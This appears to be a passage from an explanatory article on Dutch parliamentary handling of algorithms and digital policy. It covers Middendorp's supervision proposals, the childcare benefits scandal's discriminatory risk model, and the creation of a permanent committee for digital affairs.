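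The proposal for a taskforce fared slightly better than the one for a supervisor. In April the cabinet had promised to explore the idea, and in its letter of 15 October 2020 to the Tweede Kamer it chose a project group of civil servants. Middendorp had wanted the taskforce to combine knowledge from government and business and to design a supervision framework based on principles he had already set out. A group of officials could coordinate the ministries' work, but it had no reason to design a supervisor that the cabinet did not want.

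### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can receive a benefit towards the cost of childcare, which the tax authority pays in advance and settles later. For years the authority treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small mistakes such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. It then claimed back the whole amount, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017.

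An algorithm's role became clear later. The tax authority used a risk classification model that had learned from earlier applications and scored new ones. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. In July 2020 the Data Protection Authority found that the model had used applicants' nationality (Dutch or not Dutch) as an indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in May 2018 the tax authority still had the dual nationality of 1.4 million Dutch people on file, which it should have deleted years before.

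A parliamentary committee concluded on 17 December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

Middendorp's memorandum appeared more than a year before the Data Protection Authority's findings. Neither the memorandum nor his 2019 motions refer to childcare benefits, and he is not known to have commented on the risk model. His last committee debate on digitalisation took place a week before the parliamentary committee reported.

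#### What his reports would have revealed

Nobody applied Middendorp's scheme to the risk model, so this analysis considers a hypothetical case in which the tax authority had to report on the model every year.

The authority should have listed the model as high-risk, given how much money was at stake for families. But Middendorp asked for special attention at this point to economic, security and privacy risks, and left out discrimination, one of the five harms he had warned about. The authority could also have argued that the model made no decisions, because an official looked at each case it selected.

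The section on internal controls would have described that official's check, and an accountant could have confirmed that it took place. This might not have helped much. In a later Tweede Kamer committee debate, DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination, complained that the government's own audit service had overseen the tax authority for years without noticing the scandal.

Middendorp did not specify which results organisations had to report, and in this case the report's findings would have depended almost entirely on that choice. If the authority had broken down the selected applications by nationality, the report would probably have shown that it was checking people without Dutch nationality more often. If it had reported only how many selected applications turned out to be wrong, the model might have looked like a success, because every parent who lost the benefit over a missing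 signature would have counted as a correct selection.

An impact analysis of the dataset, which Verhoeven and Van der Molen wanted, would have raised the problem sooner and more directly. Anyone reviewing the model's inputs before its use would have seen nationality among them and had to ask why it was there. The results must still be checked, because a model without that field can disadvantage the same people through other characteristics, such as income or family size. Middendorp was therefore right to insist on checking results in this case, but he should not have resisted supervision of the data.

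Neither approach would have exposed the whole scandal. The tax authority also stopped the benefits of entire groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency, and its way of applying the law led to harsh repayments. A report on algorithms would not have covered either practice. If supervision came only afterwards, the first families would have lost their benefits before the first report came out.

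### Dutch supervision today

After the scandal, the coalition parties changed their position. In their agreement of December 2021, the VVD, D66, CDA and ChristenUnie promised a supervisor to guard against discrimination and arbitrariness in algorithms. On 22 April 2022, the House received a one-sentence letter from Rajkowski withdrawing Middendorp's memorandum. The letter gives no reason, but the coalition agreement had already superseded his main request.

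The new supervisor became a department of the Data Protection Authority. That department, the directorate for the coordination of algorithms, has coordinated the supervision of algorithms and AI since 2023, according to a 2025 cabinet letter to the Tweede Kamer. Other supervisors remain responsible for their own fields, much as the consultants had advised and Middendorp had proposed.

Coordination gives the department little power over an individual algorithm. In a 2023 motion recorded by the Tweede Kamer, Renske Leijten of the SP said that the Authority was not an algorithm supervisor at all and would have to work as a "centre of expertise" (translated). She wrote that the responsible state secretary had herself been tempering expectations because of the Authority's limited resources. Leijten wanted the Authority to be able to supervise how algorithms work, what they contain and how government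 uses them. Her criticism concerns the new coordinating task. The Authority can still investigate and impose fines under the GDPR when an algorithm uses personal data, as it did with the tax authority.

The government also has a public algorithm register, in which authorities describe the algorithms they use. It is closer to the notification duty of Verhoeven and Van der Molen than to Middendorp's annual reports. For a long time authorities made little use of the register. According to Computable, a large majority of the House therefore asked the cabinet to require registration and a human rights assessment for new high-risk algorithms in central government. Leijten also objected to an exception for law enforcement, and in 2023 the House voted on her motion to abolish it.

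Fraud checks remain the most contested use of algorithms. In February 2025 Barbara Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA told the House that authorities were still using risk indicators that were not transparent to select people for these checks, according to the Tweede Kamer. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* lists the motions the House then adopted on registration and on always telling people when automated risk selection contributed to a decision about them. The second comes close to Middendorp's meaningful transparency, but applies it to an area where he had worried that openness would help people evade the rules.

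The 2025 cabinet letter also contains a plan much like his reporting scheme. The board of a public body would answer to elected representatives, such as the municipal council, for an audit statement on its algorithms, and this would be the basis for its account to the central supervisor. The cabinet considered solid supervision essential to a complete and correct register. There is no sign that it took the plan from Middendorp, and audit statements are common enough in government that officials could have thought of it themselves.

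At the start of 2026, the Netherlands had a coordinating supervisor for algorithms and a register that the Interior Ministry was encouraging authorities to fill. The cabinet had consulted the public on algorithmic decisions in 2025 and was examining whether to strengthen the transparency duty in the General Administrative Law Act, which governs how public bodies make decisions about citizens.

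## A permanent parliamentary committee for digital affairs

On 8 October 2019 the cabinet sent the House three letters about AI. The State Secretary for Economic Affairs sent an action plan, the Interior Minister wrote about public values and human rights, and the Minister for Legal Protection wrote about safeguards when the government analyses data. The cabinet had coordinated the letters, but the House dealt with them in three committees, with different spokespeople in each.

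*Update vereist* ("Update required"), the 2020 final report of the Tweede Kamer's Temporary Committee on the Digital Future, recommended a permanent committee for digital affairs. Middendorp was one of the temporary committee's seven members. The Tweede Kamer set up the permanent committee in 2021.

### One subject, several committees

Most House committees mirror a ministry, and a letter usually goes to the committee that deals with the minister who signed it. According to the temporary committee, this can determine which opportunities, risks and values members discuss. It cited Utrecht University research on the debate about 5G mobile networks, in which spokespeople for economic affairs did most of the talking and health spokespeople were much less involved, although health was a relevant concern.

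The same research also covered cameras that read number plates. Members concentrated on how long the police could keep the data and never asked whether they wanted the technology at all. This is weaker evidence for a new committee, since specialists in digital policy can also focus too narrowly on a detail.

The cabinet was comfortable with the division of labour. In March 2020 Knops, then temporary Interior Minister, told a committee that the Ministry of Economic Affairs was there to seize the opportunities and his own ministry to point out the risks. He valued this as a form of checks and balances. That may work in a cabinet that meets every week, but a member of the House who sees only one of the letters reads only about the opportunities or only about the risks.

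In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020), a list of written questions about the report, the questioner cited Middendorp's memorandum on algorithms and the three AI letters as examples of the problem of digital subjects moving back and forth between committees.

### How the temporary committee came about

In February 2019 the Presidium, the House's executive board, asked a working group to explore a committee on digitalisation. The group consisted of Middendorp, Verhoeven, Kathalijne Buitenweg of GroenLinks and Chris van Dam of the CDA. *Parlementair Onderzoek Digitale Toekomst*, their research proposal (Buitenweg, Van Dam and colleagues, 2019), described the House as short of knowledge and "in a certain sense powerless" (translated). The group preferred a temporary committee because a fixed end date imposes discipline and because earlier temporary committees, such as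 the inquiry into government IT projects, had produced tangible results.

Verhoeven's motion for such a committee, which Middendorp co-signed, passed unanimously on 4 June 2019. On 2 July the House approved the proposal and appointed the four MPs who wrote it, together with Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV, Farid Azarkan of DENK and Gerrit Jan van Otterloo of the pensioners' party 50PLUS. Buitenweg became chair and Verhoeven vice-chair.

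Martin Bosma, a PVV member who sat on the Presidium, later gave a less flattering account. He said the same people had first lobbied the Presidium for a permanent committee and went to the full House when it refused. A temporary committee made up largely of supporters then studied the question and, predictably, recommended a permanent one. The proposal had left the outcome open, and Buitenweg said the members had debated the form at length. But the four people involved had already called the House powerless, so they were unlikely to conclude that it should carry on as before.

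The committee commissioned three studies. Radboud University analysed ten years of parliamentary debate, Utrecht University did the case studies, and the Rathenau Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, compared parliaments abroad. The members also visited Brussels and invited Margrethe Vestager, the European Commissioner responsible for digital policy, to The Hague. They spoke informally with Mona Keijzer, the State Secretary for Economic Affairs, but the pandemic prevented similar talks with Knops and the Minister of Justice and Security.

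### Middendorp's round table

Middendorp's own contribution is clearest in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een rondetafelgesprek* (2020), which records a meeting he chaired on 2 March 2020. The guests came from Techleap, which supports start-ups; FME and NLdigital, which represent the technology industry and digital companies; the business platform iPoort; and the trade union federation FNV.

Several guests wanted politicians to show more vision and speed. The head of Techleap, Beers, added that rules alone do not create trust. Middendorp, speaking as a VVD member, asked him which rules The Hague should spend less time on. Beers did not name any, but argued that the GDPR had made the position of Google, Facebook and YouTube almost unassailable because newcomers could not match their ability to comply.

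Middendorp's second question was about Europe. Companies often say that the EU should regulate their work because it crosses borders. In that case, he said, someone has control over digitalisation, but it is not the Dutch parliament. Ineke Dezentjé Hamming-Bluemink, the chair of FME, answered that the Netherlands needed its own agenda for faster growth alongside the European one. Middendorp later said that the House had to work out where it wanted to influence European plans and what the country should do itself.

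Middendorp challenged Lotte de Bruijn of NLdigital, who had said that companies miss opportunities if they keep digitalisation out of the boardroom, and that politicians should also deal with it at the highest level. He pointed out that the boardroom's equivalent was, if anything, the cabinet rather than the House, and asked whether the House would gain any control over digital policy if the cabinet dealt with it at a higher level. De Bruijn admitted that the comparison was imperfect, but thought that putting the subject on the agenda at every level would force people to learn about it.

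He had found a weakness in much of the advice the committee was getting. A digital minister or a team of top ministers might improve the cabinet's policy but still leave the House poorly informed. Van Dam was frustrated too, and told the guests that they had hardly touched on parliament's role. Dezentjé did suggest a House committee for digital affairs, like the one for European affairs, but she thought this would be difficult because digitalisation is part of education, the economy and much else. Later she doubted whether the House should want control over digitalisation at all, and advised it to check whether government policy was producing growth.

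Van Dam also admired colleagues who immersed themselves in AI, including Middendorp, but sometimes wondered which voters could still follow them.

### What the report found

The committee adopted its report on 14 May 2020 and presented it two weeks later. Radboud's word count showed that members had gradually come to mention digitalisation and related terms more often over twenty years, though the rise was uneven. Bosma, reading from the graph, put the number of mentions at just under 150 in 1998 and 400 in 2000, followed by a steep fall and another peak in 2015. The word count is weak evidence of how well members understood the subject.

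According to the report, often only a handful of members worked on digital affairs at any one time. Its list of recent proposals by members supports this, since Middendorp, Verhoeven or both wrote five of the eight papers from 2016 to 2019.

The House mostly put subjects on the agenda and seldom regulated them. It asked the cabinet for action plans, studies and overviews, and where it did ask for rules, they were slow to arrive. The amendment on online identity by Middendorp and Verhoeven was one exception. Members also made little use of earlier debates on similar cases, partly because those debates were scattered across committees.

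They also knew too little about European plans. The report gives the example of a motion by Middendorp on the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. He had asked the cabinet to send the House its own position and those of other member states before the European Commission published its proposal. The committee later said the cabinet had done so in two letters, in May and June 2020.

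#### Lessons from abroad

The Rathenau Institute looked at ten countries, then studied five in more depth. Germany had the nearest equivalent to a permanent committee, but it was not an encouraging example. The Bundestag set up a Committee on the Digital Agenda in 2013, which dealt with four of the fourteen ministries. Committees tied to a single ministry had more status and more often took the lead on important bills. The digital committee's members did become better informed, and they briefed colleagues in their own parties or stood in for them in debates on digital issues.

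Other parliaments relied less on a separate committee. British committees held their own inquiries, sometimes on overlapping subjects, and found it useful to approach a question from several angles. In Norway, a group led by six members from five parties organised five informal meetings a year on subjects such as self-driving cars. The British, German and American parliaments had research offices for science and technology, which the Dutch House lacked.

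The comparison could not show which arrangement worked best, because the institute did not measure how satisfied parliaments were with theirs. The British example suggests that overlap between committees is not always a problem. The German case did show a specific mistake to avoid.

#### The five recommendations

The committee advised the House to:

1. set up a permanent committee for digital affairs after the 2021 election;
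2. have it draw up a yearly knowledge agenda, a list of subjects to study, with a research budget;
3. let its staff support other committees on digital questions;
4. watch for gaps in the law and in supervision, and have the regulators report regularly and together;
5. follow European proposals, and the Dutch position on them, from an early stage.

To avoid the German problem, the new committee would deal mainly with one member of the cabinet, which would give it bills and budgets to work on and therefore some standing. If several members shared responsibility for digital policy, the House would choose one of them. The committee could still summon the others, as every committee can. Ministers could still send separate letters on related issues, but one committee would be responsible for noticing the connection.

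The questioners from the Interior committee worried that the number of committees would keep growing. They asked why digitalisation should have its own committee when discrimination and privacy, which also concern every ministry, did not. The temporary committee compared digitalisation to finance and European policy, which are specialised, matter everywhere and already had committees. That comparison is only a partial answer, since privacy is also specialised and matters everywhere. The better argument was that members lacked technical knowledge that they could build up once and use in many debates.

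### The debate of September 2020

The full House debated the report on 30 September 2020. Buitenweg and Verhoeven answered for the committee, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *Meer parlementaire grip op digitalisering*. Middendorp did not speak. Tobias van Gent, who spoke for the VVD, said that a conversation with Middendorp when Van Gent was new to the House had confirmed his impression that there was much to gain in digital policy. The two still disagreed about whether this was the third or fourth industrial revolution.

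#### Rivalry and outsourcing

Van Gent said that his party feared competition between the new committee and the existing ones. Van der Molen worried instead that members outside the new committee would behave as if they had outsourced the subject to it.

Buitenweg answered both with the example of the coronavirus app. The bill had gone to the health committee, whose members suddenly had to ask about Bluetooth and the infrastructure that Apple and Google were building. She said spokespeople from other committees had to be brought in. With a digital committee, someone would have studied these questions beforehand, and the health committee would still have decided how the app fitted into its testing policy. She expected more members to take an interest once they saw digitalisation as a matter of political choice.

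Bosma asked who would settle disputes between committees. He said that defence, the secret services and benefits all run on IT, so the new committee could claim almost anything, and that there was no referee. When Verhoeven suggested that it could take on 5G as a whole, Bosma asked what its members knew about health. Verhoeven replied that there was no perfect dividing line, that committees already quarrelled over subjects such as the European Public Prosecutor's Office, and that members would have to work it out among themselves.

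Bosma was right that the report had left this open, and his 5G example was good. Moving the whole subject to digital specialists could repeat the mistake Utrecht had found by sidelining the health spokespeople again. Buitenweg's model, in which the digital committee supplies knowledge and the other committee keeps its subject, avoids this better than Verhoeven's. But Bosma's own rule, that a bill goes to the committee of the minister who signs it first, had sent the AI letters to three different committees.

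#### A minister for digital affairs

Matthijs Sienot of D66 pressed the other parties to support a digital minister. Van der Molen thought it logical to concentrate the work in one person, as long as other ministers kept thinking about it. Van Gent said that the VVD had no firm position and wanted to hear the committee's view first.

Verhoeven said the committee considered a minister with a coordinating role very logical, but had left this out of its recommendations because the House does not decide the composition of a cabinet. He pointed out that three members of the cabinet each called themselves the coordinator for digital policy. Bosma congratulated himself on getting a coalition member to say the cabinet was badly organised.

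Verhoeven spoke for the whole committee here, so Middendorp presumably had no great objection. But there is no statement of his own in favour of a digital minister, and his question to De Bruijn in March suggests he did not expect such a minister to solve the House's problem.

#### The vote

Van der Molen tabled a motion, co-signed by Van Gent and others, for the House to adopt all five recommendations and declare its firm intention to set up the committee after the election. On 6 October every party except the PVV voted in favour, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Meer parlementaire grip op digitalisering* (2020). The PVV's Van Weerdenburg had put her name to the report, but her party voted against its main recommendation.

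The House decides on its own organisation, so this motion did not need a minister's support. But it still depended on the next House, which was free to decide otherwise.

Two months later, in the December debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, Middendorp put his remark about asking one ministry after another for supervision to Verhoeven as a question. Verhoeven agreed, but stressed that the House's first task was to check the cabinet, which it did by examining bills wherever they came up. This was the closest Middendorp came to making the committee's argument in his own words, and he applied it to the supervision of algorithms, the subject he knew best.

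### The committee since 2021

The new House kept the promise and set up the Committee for Digital Affairs in 2021. Middendorp, Verhoeven, Buitenweg and Van Dam had all left by then. In their report, they had argued for a permanent committee partly because what a temporary one learns tends to be lost when its members move on.

In January 2022 Alexandra van Huffelen of D66 became state secretary at the Interior Ministry, with digitalisation in her title and a coordinating role. There was still no minister for digital affairs, but the committee now had one main person to deal with, which had been an aim of the report. Zsolt Szabó of the PVV, the only party that had voted against the committee, succeeded her in 2024. When the PVV left the government in June 2025, Eddie van Marum of the farmers' party BBB took over.

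A state secretary does not normally attend the weekly meeting of ministers. Dezentjé had complained about this in 2020, when she said that digital policy deserved a place in cabinet meetings. Other ministries also remained responsible for parts of digital policy. For example, the Minister of Economic Affairs, Beljaarts, answered Rajkowski's questions about OpenAI in 2024.

The committee did provide a forum for digital proposals. In 2024 two of its members, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra, wrote an initiative memorandum on the government's dependence on American cloud companies to store its data and run its software. Their paper was debated, unlike Middendorp's, and in March 2025 the House adopted a series of motions on reducing that dependence.
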